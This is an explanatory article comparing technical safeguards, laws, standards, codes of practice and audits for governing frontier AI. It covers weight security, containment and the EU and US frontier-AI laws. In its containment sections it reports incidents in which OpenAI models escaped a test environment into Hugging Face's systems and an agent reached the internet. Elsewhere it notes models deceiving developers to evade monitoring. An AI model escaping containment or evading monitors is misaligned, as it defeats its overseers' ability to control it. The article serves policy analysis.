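# How technical measures, laws, standards, codes of practice and third-party testing compare as tools for governing AI

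## What are the five tools, and how can they be compared?

AI governance is the effort to control how people build, test, release and use artificial intelligence. Much of it now concerns frontier models, the general-purpose AI models at or near the highest level of capability. Only a few companies train such models, and the company that trains one is its developer. Governments and developers rely mainly on five tools to keep frontier models safe:

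- A technical measure is a safeguard built into a model, its hardware or the systems around it.
- A law imposes duties that a state can enforce.
- A technical standard is a document from a standards body that specifies how to meet a requirement. It is voluntary unless a law makes it binding.
- A code of practice is a set of commitments that companies choose to sign. Officials sometimes help draw one up under a law, to show companies how to comply with it.
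- Third-party testing and auditing bring in outsiders. A tester measures a model's abilities or safeguards, while an auditor examines whether the developer's claims are true and its practices meet a stated requirement.

Liability for harm, the terms of insurance and the conditions that governments attach to their own purchases also shape what developers do.

In practice, the tools depend on one another. A law can make a standard binding, the standard can require a technical measure, and an auditor can check whether the measure is in place. The tools are therefore best compared by what each one adds and what it needs from the others.

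### Why frontier models are hard to govern

Developers know far more about their models than outsiders do. In August 2026, for example, outsiders learned from a report by Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, that the company had a model it called "Model 2" and had no plans to release. According to Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026), the company was already using it heavily for coding, generating data and agentic work, meaning tasks a model carries out on its own over many steps.

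Safeguards can also fail without the public knowing. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* describes an eleven-month gap in protection, which also became public through Anthropic's own report. But developers don't know everything about their own systems. In April 2026, Anthropic confirmed only after an outside tip that a few contractors had exploited a flaw to get an access key and were using models outside their assigned work.

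Asking the developer doesn't always produce the missing information. The office of US Representative Casar sent Anthropic a follow-up letter listing questions the company had not fully answered about security incidents. One was whether Anthropic could now affirm, after reviewing 141,006 test runs, that the three incidents it had found were the only ones.

Models also change faster than laws do. According to Franklin (2026), in *Most AI Governance Doesn't Govern*, the EU AI Act took roughly three years to go from proposal to enforcement. The step from GPT-4, OpenAI's 2023 model, to the deployment of autonomous agents took roughly two. Delay matters more when rules become outdated quickly, and some early rules relied on a technical assumption that was already in doubt by early 2025. *Governing AI Beyond the Pretraining Frontier* (2025) points out that nearly every major regulation then in force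 or in draft assumed that capability comes mainly from "scaling" pretraining, which means using ever more data and computing power in the first and largest stage of training.

US state lawmakers introduced over 1,200 AI bills in 2025 and enacted almost 150, according to *Mapping AI Policy* (Curl and Rozenshtein, 2026). But the bills cover subjects ranging from deepfakes to biased decision-making to rogue AI systems, so the total reveals little about how many concern frontier models.

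### One requirement in five forms

The five tools are easier to tell apart when they are applied to the same requirement, such as keeping a model's weights secure. Weights are the numbers that training produces, and anyone who copies the files containing them can run the model without the developer's filters or monitoring.

RAND's *Securing AI Model Weights*, a 2024 report by the US research institute, defines the five security levels usually used to judge how well model weights are protected. The report identifies 38 distinct ways to attack, according to Irregular's *Securing AI Model Weights*, a summary from the security firm whose chief executive co-wrote it. Faisal (2026) explains in *OpenAI and Anthropic 'Highly Vulnerable' to Nation-State Hackers, Security Reviews Warn* that a developer at level 3 can keep out criminal gangs. Stopping hackers who work for a government takes level 4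 or 5.

As a technical measure, "protect the weights" means changing the systems themselves. A developer can cut them off from outside networks, let fewer employees near the files, or tie the files to particular machines. The company OPAQUE has published a specification of this last kind, the Weight Custody Manifest, which locks weights to approved hardware. Its public demonstration ran on synthetic evidence instead of real chips, as reported by Pogorelec (2026), in *A new open standard locks AI weights to approved hardware*. (OPAQUE's document is an "open standard" only in the loose sense, since a vendor wrote it and not a standards body.)

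A law makes the requirement mandatory and sets a penalty for breaking it. The EU AI Act, for example, requires developers of the most capable models to ensure an "adequate" level of cybersecurity. This wording makes the developers responsible but leaves open what they must do.

A technical standard can define what counts as "adequate". In August 2026 the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) issued draft guidance on the security of AI data centres. The guidance is voluntary, but *A New Framework for AI Data Center Security* (2026), a law firm's briefing on the draft, says that NIST's expectations may end up in federal purchasing requirements. Companies that want government contracts would then have a strong reason to follow the guidance.

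In a code of practice, developers might promise to reach RAND's level 3 before training any model above a certain ability, and a developer that disliked the terms could decline to sign. Many developers also publish their own safety framework, which describes the risks they test for and what they will do if they find them. Because each company writes its own framework, it also decides what its promises cover. In an August 2026 risk report, Anthropic described sophisticated insiders and state hackers with novel attack methods as "out of scope" for its current safeguards, according to Faisal.

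Outside testers would try to steal the weights, with the developer's permission. Auditors would check access records, interview staff and compare their findings with the developer's claims. Both depend on how much access the developer gives them. In December 2026 the Financial Times reported that security assessments had placed both OpenAI and Anthropic at or below level 3 (cited in Mehta, 2026, *OpenAI, Anthropic Cybersecurity Gaps Raise Concerns Over China-Backed Hackers*). Anthropic objected that RAND had made the assessments without access to its internal systems. That is a reasonable complaint about method, but it doesn't show that Anthropic's security is adequate, because the company had already conceded in its own August report that its security would not stop such attackers. The report also said that no frontier developer met that standard.

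### Three ways to write a rule

Laws, standards and codes all contain requirements, which can take three forms. The distinction comes from *Management-Based Regulation* (Coglianese and Lazer, 2003), which sorts rules by the stage of a firm's work at which they intervene.

A technology-based rule applies when the firm acts and prescribes the measure, for example that the firm keep the weights only on hardware that encrypts them. A performance-based rule applies to the output and prescribes the result, for example that no unauthorised person obtains a copy. A management-based rule applies at the planning stage. It requires the firm to work out who might steal the weights and how, choose its own defences, write them down, and then monitor and correct them.

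US meat and poultry plants have worked under a management-based rule since the 1990s. Each plant must identify the hazards at every stage of processing, find the points where it can control them, set a limit for each point and keep records. Regulators don't approve the resulting plan in advance, but they can inspect it and the records and take their own samples.

Coglianese and Lazer argue that which type works best depends on how cheaply the government can measure the result, or something that tracks it closely, and on how similar firms are to each other and over time. When the government can measure results cheaply, performance-based rules work well because each firm can look for the least costly way to comply. If firms all do roughly the same thing with stable technology, the government can work out a good method once and require everyone to use it.

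The case for management-based rules is strongest where neither condition holds. Firms then know much more than the regulator about what would work, and requiring them to plan puts that knowledge to use. But a firm may neglect its plan, or write it without taking the public's interest seriously. Some laws even allow the neglect, as in Massachusetts, which requires large users of toxic chemicals to plan reductions but not to carry out the plans.

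Frontier AI looks like a strong candidate for the management-based approach. One model can serve many purposes, each with its own risks, so Coglianese and Crum (2025) conclude in *Regulating Multifunctionality* that one-size-fits-all prescriptions will not work. They also see problems with performance standards and after-the-fact liability. Their companion article, *Leashes, not guardrails* (2025), argues for mandatory risk management because AI is too varied and changeable for fixed barriers.

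That argument is about AI in general, and it is weaker for some requirements, such as protecting the weights of frontier models from theft. Few companies hold these weights, and the basic defences (fewer people with access, fewer outside connections) are much the same for all of them, so a regulator could probably prescribe those defences without doing much harm. Measuring how secure the weights are is harder, because a competent thief may leave no trace and a year without a known theft proves little. A staged attack by hired experts would be a decent proxy. A sensible rule might therefore prescribe a few measures, test the defences occasionally, and leave the rest to each company's own plan.

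### Six questions to ask of each tool

Six criteria distinguish the tools: whom each tool binds, who writes its requirements, what evidence shows compliance, how quickly its writers can revise them, what follows a breach, and what could go wrong even if everyone complied.

The first question concerns both companies and models. Many proposals apply to any model above some technical threshold. *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (2025) objects that "today's frontier is tomorrow's old news" and proposes regulating the firms at the frontier instead. The difference matters for theft of model weights, because an intruder in a company's network may reach several models, including some below the threshold.

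Choosing whether government or industry writes the technical requirements involves a trade-off. Hadfield and Clark (2026), in *Regulatory Markets*, describe a "technical deficit" in government, which struggles to turn legal requirements into technical ones quickly. Giving the job to industry creates what they call a "democratic deficit", because technical requirements involve choices about values that nobody elected industry to make.

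A tool can protect against one risk and miss a related one. Securing a model's weights, for example, does not prevent distillation, in which a company collects the model's answers in bulk and trains its own model on them. A developer could therefore lose much of the value of its weights even if they were perfectly secure. US security agencies said in September 2026 that six China-based firms had run large-scale distillation campaigns against American models, according to eSecurity Planet's *NSA, FBI, CISA Warn of Industrial-Scale AI Model Distillation Attacks* (2026).

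The table gives rough answers for the requirement to protect weights. Individual laws and codes depart from them.

| | Technical measure | Law | Technical standard | Code of practice | Outside testing or audit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Whom it binds | Anyone who uses the protected system | Every developer within its scope | Adopters, or everyone if a law requires it | Signatories | Developers that agree, or that a law obliges, to let outsiders in |
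| Who writes the requirement | Engineers at the developer or a vendor | Legislators and regulators | Experts in a standards body, many from industry | Companies, sometimes with officials | Whoever sets the test or the audit criteria |
| Evidence of compliance | The defence holds under attack | Filings and inspections | An assessment against the text | Mostly the signatories' own reports | Test results or an auditor's findings |
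| Speed of revision | Days to months | Years | Often years | Months | Weeks to months |
| What follows a breach | The system blocks the act, or the thief gets in | Fines or orders | Loss of a certificate, or legal penalties if a law relies on it | Bad publicity, sometimes closer official scrutiny | Nothing, unless someone acts on the report |
| What it cannot see | Routes the engineers did not foresee | What developers do not disclose | Threats newer than the text | Companies that did not sign | Whatever the developer kept closed |

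### Two earlier attempts to keep score

Two studies from 2026 compared and graded governance instruments. In *Closing the AI Trust Gap*, Papakonstantinou, Canca and colleagues (2026) rated ten instruments as None, Partial or Strong. They chose the ten for variety, including UNESCO's guidance, the EU AI Act's rules for high-risk systems, a technical benchmark and a corporate toolkit. They describe eight dimensions, but their published table has only seven: impact, measurement, assurance, lifecycle coverage, market signalling, credibility and legitimacy.

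Most of the ten instruments did well on process, with eight rated Strong for credibility and four for assurance. No instrument was rated Strong for impact, and the authors found that none requires evidence that an AI system benefits the people it serves. Six were rated None for market signalling, which is roughly whether a buyer can tell a trustworthy product from an imitation. Only the Digital Trust Label, a Swiss consumer mark, was rated Strong on this measure.

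Papakonstantinou and colleagues conclude that AI needs independent certification. They may be right, but their conclusion depends partly on the dimensions they chose. They credit labels with sending a signal to the market, but none of their seven dimensions is plainly about penalties, which are the main thing a law has and a label lacks. They also graded a part of the AI Act that is separate from the part governing frontier models.

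Franklin scored 21 instruments, including laws, declarations and companies' safety frameworks, on how well they cover 29 kinds of risk. An instrument scored 0 if it didn't mention the risk, 1 if it mentioned the risk without any operative provision, 2 if it had specific provisions, and 3 if it had provisions backed by enforcement. The average over all 609 combinations was 0.64. When the risks were grouped into eight domains, 58% of the scores were 0 and only 2% were 3. Almost all the 3s went to the EU's AI Act and Digital Services Act.

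The low average is less damning than it sounds. A standard for data-centre security would score 0 on nearly all of the 29 risks and could still do its job very well. The pattern by type of instrument is more informative. On security and conflict, Anthropic's safety framework averaged 2.3, level with Google DeepMind's and just ahead of OpenAI's at 2.0, while the AI Act managed 0.5. On economic risks such as market concentration, where the developers are themselves part of the problem, Anthropic's framework fell to 0.3 and Google DeepMind's to 0. (The figures don't quite fit together. Franklin also writes that no voluntary framework scored 3 on any risk, and a plain average of 2.3 is impossible without at least one 3.)

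Both studies mostly grade what documents contain. Franklin acknowledges this, describing even his top score as a sign of "intent as opposed to efficacy". Intent and efficacy differ greatly in the case of securing model weights. In April 2026 Anthropic's framework had the joint highest security score of all 21 instruments. Four months later the company reported that its security was not good enough to stop state hackers using novel methods. The security domain covers more than theft of the weights, so the score and the report are compatible, but anyone who had relied on the score to judge whether the weights were safe would have been wrong.

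## What can technical measures do on their own?

Of the five tools, only a technical measure can stop a dangerous act while it is happening. Laws, standards, codes and audits all depend on people reading them and changing what they do. This is why technical measures have a reputation as the fastest and least bureaucratic tool, which they mostly deserve once a developer has installed them. But someone still has to decide to install them and keep them switched on.

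| Kind of measure | What it prevents | Who installs it | How an outsider could check it | Status in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Filtering of training data | The model learning a dangerous skill | The developer | Test the released model for the skill | In use |
| Safeguards that block requests | Dangerous answers | Whoever runs the model | Attack the safeguards, with permission | In use |
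| Access tiers | Unvetted users reaching the strongest abilities | The developer | Examine who got access and why | In use |
| Security of weights | Theft of the model | The developer and its cloud provider | Stage a theft | In use, of uneven quality |
| Containment and shutdown | The model acting outside its test environment | The developer | Attack the boundary, and time a surprise halt | In use |
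| Marks on AI-generated content | People passing off AI content as human work | The developer | Run the detector on known samples | In use |
| Chip-based checks | Secret training runs, or chips in forbidden places | The chipmaker | Try to tamper with the chips | Mostly proposals |

### Leaving a skill out of the model

A developer can try to keep a model from helping with cyberattacks by removing cybersecurity data from its training. Moonshot, a Chinese developer, did this with Kimi K3.1 Pro, announced in October 2026. Kimi is an open-weight model, meaning that anyone can download its weights. According to InternetUA's *Щоб не озброїти хакерів* (2026), Moonshot removed the data from both the training text and the reinforcement learning environments, which are practice tasks where a model learns by trial and reward.

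Moonshot measured the filter's effect on its own test of exploiting real software flaws. A version trained without the filter solved 90.5% of the tasks and the released version solved 81%, as Constantin reported in *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills* (2026). The previous model, Kimi K3, solved 33.3%. The filter therefore removed only about a sixth of the improvement over Kimi K3, and the released model is still far better at hacking than its predecessor.

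Moonshot's stated aim was to avoid publishing weights that would raise the limit of what freely available models can do, which is a narrower goal than making the model harmless. By its count, V4.1-Flash, an open model from its rival DeepSeek, scored 85.7%. Kimi scored below that with the filter and would have scored above it without the filter, so the filter worked by Moonshot's own standard. But the limit rises whenever a less cautious company releases a stronger open model, and every other developer can then match that model and still claim not to have raised the limit.

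All these figures come from Moonshot, and *Kimi K3.1 Pro* (Maier, 2026) pointed out that nobody outside the company could check them before the weights came out. Outsiders can now run their own hacking tests on the released model, and the British and American governments' testing institutes had already examined the earlier model in *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (UK AISI and CAISI, 2026). But Moonshot did not release the unfiltered version, so outsiders still cannot check the 9.5-point difference.

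Kimi still seems to handle ordinary programming well despite the filter. Moonshot reported 65.7% on Terminal-Bench 4.0, a test of coding agents, against 66.4% for Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5. The unfiltered version might have scored higher, so this is weak evidence of how much filtering reduced performance. Filtering also has an important advantage for open models because it stays with the weights after they leave the developer. But anyone who holds the weights can modify the model to undo the filtering, and Moonshot cannot recall the copies.

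### Blocking requests and vetting users

A developer that keeps a model's weights private can leave a dangerous skill in the model and control who uses it. On 9 November 2026 Anthropic released Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2, which are the same underlying model. Fable has strong cybersecurity and biology safeguards, and anyone can use it. Mythos has lighter safeguards, and organisations that want it must apply through a verification programme for cybersecurity or life sciences, according to Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026). Both cost $8 per million input tokens and $40 per million output tokens (a token is a word or part of one), so access to Mythos depends on vetting rather than price.

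Anthropic has good reason to keep the two apart. In its tests, Mythos took 31 minutes to write working attack code for an already disclosed flaw in the core of Windows, according to Axios' *Anthropic releases Mythos-level model for general use* (2026).

Fable's cyber safeguards work in two stages, as SC Media described when Anthropic launched the first version, Fable 5, in June. First, a detector reads the model's activations, the numbers it computes while working on an answer, and flags signs of misuse. A classifier, a second model trained to recognise harmful exchanges, then makes the final decision on the flagged traffic. When the safeguards block a request, a less capable model answers instead. At launch, this was Claude Opus 4.8.

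The safeguards triggered in less than 5% of sessions on average, and Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5* (2026) concedes that they would sometimes catch harmless requests. Serious attackers are presumably a tiny fraction of users, so many of those interruptions probably affected people doing legitimate work. This is hard to avoid in cybersecurity. Anthropic gives the example of scanning code for vulnerabilities, which defenders do to fix them and attackers do to break in.

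Outsiders can attack the safeguards and report what they find, and Anthropic runs a programme for this on HackerOne, a platform for reporting security flaws. A successful attack proves that a safeguard has a flaw. Repeated failures are weaker evidence that it works, and Anthropic itself describes breaking its cyber safeguards as extremely difficult but possible. Outsiders also can't see whether the filters are on for everyone. Anthropic's bioweapon filters were off for some contractors' chats for eleven months, and tests of the public product would probably never have revealed this.

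Access tiers are even harder to check from outside. Project Glasswing, the programme through which Anthropic first gave Mythos models to cyber defenders, grew in June from about 50 organisations to roughly 200 in more than 15 countries, according to Help Net Security's *Anthropic’s Claude Fable 5 is out for public use*. Each organisation has its own employees, contractors and passwords, so the risk of a leak grows as more organisations join. To judge the vetting, an auditor would need to see the applications, including the rejected ones, and find out what the approved users did with their access. A government can also override the company's choices about access, as when government directives forced Anthropic to withdraw earlier versions of both models, which Gangwar noted in *Claude Fable 5.2 brings big gains in coding and robotics* (2026).

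### Guarding the weights and containing the model

Request filters and vetting only work while the developer controls every copy of the weights, so securing the weights matters more than either. Outsiders see very little of this security. OpenAI, for example, has described login checks that respond to signs of risk, and permissions that give each job on its research computers only the access it needs. Such a description can show that a company has thought about the problem, but not that its defenses would stop a capable thief. The assessments that put OpenAI and Anthropic at or below RAND's level 3 suggest that a state-backed thief might succeed.

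Containment addresses a different danger, that the model itself will act outside the environment its developer intended. In July 2026, OpenAI models broke out of an internal test and into the systems of Hugging Face, a platform that hosts AI models. OpenAI has since rebuilt its research environment. *Managing frontier AI risk*, which OpenAI published on 18 November, describes the different measures the company relies on for research, internal use and public release.

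During research, OpenAI trains frontier models without an internet connection. It uses three barriers, according to 日本時事新聞's *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表 訓練はネット遮断、停止は35秒以内* (2026), a Japanese news report. A sandbox limits what the model can access, a virtual machine separates the job from the host computer, and a network boundary cuts the whole cluster off from the internet. OpenAI also uses its strongest models to attack these barriers. They found ways to escape hardened virtual machines and new paths to the internet, according to OpenAI's *Securing our frontier model training environment*.

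If the barriers fail, OpenAI can stop the job. Its Control Room system connects to every research job in which a model produces output, and halts that output within 35 seconds of a decision to intervene, according to OpenAI's *Control Room*. The halt can take that long because the systems that run the model store their permission to run for a short time before checking it again. OpenAI is trying to eliminate this delay. The halt takes effect on those systems, so it works even if a researcher didn't write a stop function. Model output also stops if Control Room itself goes down.

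The 35 seconds begin only when someone decides to stop, and hours can pass before then. On 20 September, an agent in training reached an outside chatbot over the internet. Monitoring raised an alert about 12 minutes after the first successful query, and a staff member acknowledged it three minutes later, as Stan reported in *OpenAI took 2.5 hours to stop an AI agent that got online* (2026). OpenAI expected the run to stop automatically at that point, but it didn't, and employees had to shut it down manually about two and a half hours after the alert.

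Under the procedure in OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), published in August, staff should pause the activity behind a highest-priority alert unless they can establish within 30 minutes that it is a false alarm. If the September alert had that priority, the software performed well within the company's targets, but the response came about two hours late. Control Room can carry out a halt quickly only after someone orders it.

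Containment also ends when employees start using a model for their own work. At OpenAI, the model can then reach the internet, internal messages and the company's source code. OpenAI then relies mostly on monitoring, classifiers and alignment (training the model to behave as its developer intends). It concedes that alignment alone can't yet be trusted to prevent harm during research, so its case for letting employees use the model depends on a safety review between research and internal use.

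Shutting down a model after public release is even harder. Experts cited by Stan note that large models run across data centres around the world, that engineers design these centres to keep working when one part fails, and that a developer may not control all of them. No one can centrally shut down an open-weight model.

An outsider could check OpenAI's system by attacking the barriers, or by ordering a halt without warning and timing it, but only with the company's consent. OpenAI has begun to allow some outside assessment. Four organisations (Apollo Research, Goodfire, METR and Transluce) are to assess its alignment, safeguards and monitoring, according to OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments*.

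### Marks on content and checks on chips

Marks on AI-generated content guard against deception. Developers can attach a signed record to a file or hide a pattern in the content itself, as Google does with its SynthID marks. (The EU has a code of practice on the subject.)

Text is harder to watermark than other media because it has little room for a hidden signal. Kirchenbauer and colleagues proposed a method in *A Watermark for Large Language Models* (2023). Before the model chooses each token, a secret key sorts the vocabulary into a favoured part and the rest, and the software makes the model more likely to choose from the favoured part. Readers notice little, but anyone with the key can count the favoured tokens. If half the vocabulary is favoured each time, an unmarked text of 200 tokens should contain about 100 favoured ones, with a standard deviation of about 7. A text with 140 is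 5.7 standard deviations above the average, which would happen by chance less than once in a hundred million texts.

A mark of this kind is good evidence that a particular company's model wrote the text. The absence of a mark shows very little, because many models don't add one and people who run open-weight models can choose whether to.

Chip-based checks would shift the work from the developer to the chipmaker. Yonadav Shavit's *What Does It Take to Catch a Chinchilla?* (2023) proposed a way to verify large training runs. Each chip would occasionally save a snapshot of the weights in its memory. The developer would keep records of its training runs, and inspectors would check that snapshots from a sample of chips match those records. Governments would also have to track who buys chips, so that nobody could assemble a large unrecorded supply. A regulator could then check how much computation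 a developer had used without relying on the developer's figure. This matters for laws that apply above a compute threshold.

A simpler proposal is to check where chips are located. A trusted server sends a chip a request that only that chip can answer, and times the reply. Signals travel through optical fibre at about 200 kilometres per millisecond, so a reply within 10 milliseconds means the chip is at most about 1,000 kilometres from the server. This could help to enforce export controls, but it would not show what the chip was computing.

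Some AI chips on sale can already produce signed evidence of the software they are running, and OPAQUE's Weight Custody Manifest builds on this ability. But this falls far short of a working system for inspecting training runs. Chips already in data centres may lack the necessary features, and a country that distrusted the chipmaker would have little reason to trust the chips' reports. Even perfect records of computation would not show whether a developer had filtered its data or switched on its safeguards.

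### Are they the fastest and least bureaucratic tool?

Technical measures are clearly the fastest once they are in operation. Fable's classifier can step in during a conversation, which no court or standards committee can do. Building them takes longer. OpenAI began its response to the July breach on 5 July, and on 18 August it was still holding back a significant number of research jobs until they met its new security requirements. Kahn reported in *OpenAI pauses training a second time after saying its AI agents escaped* (2026) that the September escape followed upgrades that proved insufficient. OpenAI described the rebuilt environment on 23 October, more than three months after it began its response. That is still far quicker than the EU AI Act, which took about three years.

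The description "least bureaucratic" is more doubtful. An access tier is in effect a licensing scheme in which a company issues the licences. OpenAI's models must pass a safety review before moving from one stage to the next, an internal advisory group can examine the decision, and a board committee oversees the process. Much of this seems sensible, but it is still bureaucracy, and the public has little say in it.

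The measures also cost money. OpenAI estimates that monitoring adds roughly 20% to the computing cost of the model use it monitors, and it says that securing its research environment brought "great cost and delays". The total cost is unknown because the company has not disclosed how much of its computing it monitors, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI puts a 20% compute cost on its new AI safety monitoring*, which also reports that OpenAI does not plan to pass the monitoring cost on to customers.

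Some safeguards pay for themselves. Fable's filters let Anthropic sell to everyone a model that it would otherwise offer only to vetted organisations. Containing models during research brings in no new customers, and much of the benefit goes to outsiders such as Hugging Face. Without outside pressure, developers will therefore probably invest more in safeguards that increase sales than in containment. OpenAI did much of its containment work only after its models had broken into another company.

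Laws and audits largely depend on technical measures to give them something to require or check. An order to shut down a model achieves nothing if nobody has built a way to do it, and an auditor can't measure how quickly a halt system works if there isn't one. But a legal demand can come first and prompt the engineering. For example, California's governor signed an order on 18 September that directs state officials to work towards a "kill switch" for frontier models and to test it regularly.

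In *Democratic governance of frontier AI, part II*, OpenAI asks governments to require developers, and the firms that host and deploy models, to secure the systems they control. The request is partly self-interested, since a common rule would make competitors bear similar costs. It is also consistent with an incident in July, when OpenAI was running its models with reduced safeguards to measure their full hacking ability and the remaining controls failed to contain them.

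## What do binding laws require, and can regulators enforce them?

The US federal government has not yet created the common legal duty that OpenAI asked for. It does not regulate the development of frontier models, according to *What Are Frontier AI Models*, a guide from the think tank Third Way. The European Union does, and California, New York and Illinois have passed their own laws.

These laws are mostly management-based, meaning they require developers to make their own plans for managing risk. They also require developers to report serious incidents. The laws differ most in what officials can do when a developer's plan is honest and complete but inadequate.

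### What the EU AI Act demands

Much of the AI Act concerns particular uses of AI. The European Commission's *AI Act* page lists nine banned practices, including social scoring, and a set of "high-risk" uses, such as software that sorts job applications. A separate chapter on general-purpose models has applied since August 2025, although providers of models already on the market by then have until August 2027 to comply.

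Every developer that offers a general-purpose model in the EU must keep technical documentation, explain the model's abilities and limits to companies that build on it, adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of the training data. Developers of open models are exempt from the first two duties unless the model falls into a higher tier.

That tier is for models with "systemic risk". The Act presumes that a model belongs there if its training took more than 10^25 floating-point operations (an operation is roughly one addition or multiplication). The developer must notify the European Commission within two weeks of crossing this threshold or learning that it will. The developer can argue that the model does not pose such risks. The Commission can also place a model in the tier if its training used fewer operations than the threshold.

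Article 55 of the Act adds four duties. The developer must evaluate the model, including by attacking it, and must assess and reduce the systemic risks. It must also report serious incidents "without undue delay" and keep the model and its physical infrastructure adequately secure. The article doesn't specify how many tests to run or how much risk is too much. A code of practice supplies some of this detail for companies that sign it, and harmonised standards may later do so with more legal force.

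The Commission could not punish breaches of these duties until 2 August 2026. Its AI Office can now demand documents and, if those are not enough, evaluate the model or appoint independent experts to do so. It can ask for access to the model, including the source code. If the evaluation raises a serious concern, the Commission can require the developer to reduce the risk. It can also restrict the model's sale or order its withdrawal from the EU market.

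Fines can reach 3% of worldwide yearly turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. A developer can be fined just for refusing an information request, wherever it is headquartered, according to Stan (2026), in *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*.

### What the EU has done with its powers

The AI Office sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August, three weeks after its powers took effect. According to Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*, developers of models with systemic risk received additional questions about Article 55. Mätzler, whose firm represents model developers, describes the office's approach before August as very cooperative. The requests showed that the office now expected developers to have their documentation ready and to have either signed the code of practice or found another way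 to comply.

The office also opened a complaint tool, a whistleblower tool and a reporting channel for companies that build on the models. These may matter more than the questionnaires, because a developer can't disclose what it doesn't know. Anthropic, for example, confirmed its contractors' misuse of an access key only after an outside tip.

According to *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026), the Commission sent OpenAI and Anthropic further questions in November about their recent safety incidents. It asked how many incidents there had been, where they had affected the EU and what the companies had changed in response. It also asked about reports that new frontier models are becoming harder to monitor.

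Those questions are sensible, but asking them is the Commission's mildest power. In an open letter that Uuk summarises, three civil society groups, two members of the European Parliament and several researchers urged EU leaders to go further, with evaluations and, if necessary, fines and removal from the market. They also pointed out that the Act's most demanding duties depend on what developers declare about themselves, and called for the EU to build the capacity to check those declarations, including figures for computing power and test results.

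The obvious weakness is a shortage of staff. The evaluation unit had 36 people when the powers took effect, according to *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team* (Stan, 2026). That team can read documents, hire experts and investigate a few models properly. It probably can't repeat the developers' own tests on every new model, so it has to choose its cases well and trust the developers' results for many of the others.

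After four months, there is little evidence that these powers change developers' behaviour beyond making them prepare documents and answer questions. No public case yet shows the Commission making a developer alter or delay a model.

The EU has also postponed the Act's duties for high-risk uses. Under an amendment in force since July, they will apply from 2 December 2027, or from 2 August 2028 for AI built into regulated products such as medical devices. The delay does not affect the duties for frontier models.

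### The American states

California's SB 53, the first US law on the safety of frontier models, took effect on 1 January 2026. The state's governor, Gavin Newsom, had vetoed a stricter bill, SB 1047, in 2024, objecting to "a solution that is not informed by an empirical trajectory analysis" of AI, according to Bloomberg Government's *What Businesses Need to Know About California’s AI Safety Law*. Newsom then set up a working group, which produced *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025) and its motto, "trust but verify". SB 53 largely followed the group's recommendations, according to Inside Global Tech's *California Governor Signs Landmark AI Safety Legislation* (2025).

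SB 53 applies to models trained with more than 10^26 operations, ten times the EU's threshold. Any developer of such a model must publish a transparency report when it releases the model and must tell the state about critical safety incidents. FPF's *California's SB 53* notes that the law also protects whistleblowers. A developer with more than $500 million in yearly revenue must also publish a safety framework and follow it. It must send the results of its catastrophic-risk assessments to the Governor's Office of Emergency Services every three months by default, though Bloomberg Government points out that the developer can specify another frequency.

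New York's RAISE Act uses the same two thresholds and also requires published frameworks. The legislature first passed a version that would have barred developers from releasing a model that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm, but the final law dropped the ban. Large developers must register with the state by 1 January 2027, when the law takes effect, according to Bot Mutiny's *New York's AI Safety Law Makes the Biggest AI Companies Report Disasters* (2026). They must report incidents within 72 hours, compared with 15 days in California.

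The Illinois legislature passed SB 315 with broad support, and in June the bill was awaiting the governor's signature (Edinger, 2026, *Illinois' Landmark AI Law Sets a New Standard for Oversight*). It had become law by October. It has the same core of transparency, safety frameworks and incident reporting, and adds a yearly outside audit.

How these laws define an incident matters more than their reporting deadlines, which get most of the attention. In California and New York, the theft of a model's weights counts as a critical safety incident only if it results in death or bodily injury, and the same condition applies to a loss of control. If a foreign intelligence service copied a frontier model's weights and simply kept them, neither state's theft clause would require a report. This is a strange result for laws meant to warn officials early, because a stolen model is most useful to the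 thief before anyone has been hurt.

New York and California both exempt incident reports from their public records laws, so the public will learn less than the word "transparency" suggests. Some secrecy is justified, because a detailed account of a security hole helps attackers. But it also prevents outsiders from telling whether the state acted on a report.

### The proposed federal law

In July 2026 Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, introduced the FRONTIER Act (H.R. 9925), which focuses on frontier models. Their earlier discussion draft, the Great American AI Act, also covered topics such as AI literacy and workforce development, according to FPF's *Frontier AI Goes Federal*.

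It has three tiers, set out in the U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026), and each tier carries the duties of those below it:

- A frontier developer has trained, or begun to train, a model above 10^26 operations. It must publish a transparency report with each release and report critical safety incidents.
- A large frontier developer has also had more than $50 million in revenue and spent at least $1 billion on AI development over the past three years. It must publish and follow a safety framework, register with the Department of Commerce, pay for a yearly audit and report regularly on risks from its internal use of models.
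- A very large frontier developer has had more than $5 billion in revenue and spent at least $10 billion. It must also hire a government-licensed auditor to judge whether its safeguards are adequate.

The federal bill's spending test would fix a gap in the state laws. A well-funded laboratory could spend billions on a frontier model but sell so little that it falls below the $500 million revenue threshold in California and New York. The federal bill would cover that laboratory once it had taken in $50 million over three years.

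The bill also defines incidents more broadly. Unauthorised access to a model's weights or loss of control of a model would count even if nobody was harmed. Both the bill and SB 53 cover a model that deceives its developer to get around monitoring, if this happens outside a test designed to provoke it and shows a materially greater risk of catastrophe.

| | EU AI Act | California SB 53 | New York RAISE Act | FRONTIER Act |
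|---|---|---|---|---|
| Status | Duties since August 2025, fines since August 2026 | In force since January 2026 | In force from January 2027 | A bill |
| Computing threshold | 10^25 operations for the extra duties | 10^26 | 10^26 | 10^26 |
| Who must have a published safety framework | Nobody, though the developer must assess and reduce risks | Developers with over $500 million in yearly revenue | Developers with over $500 million in yearly revenue | Large and very large developers |
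| Deadline for incident reports | Without undue delay | 15 days, or 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury | 72 hours | 72 hours, or 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury |
| Maximum penalty | 3% of turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher | $1 million per violation | $1 million for a first violation, $3 million for later ones | $1 million per violation per day |

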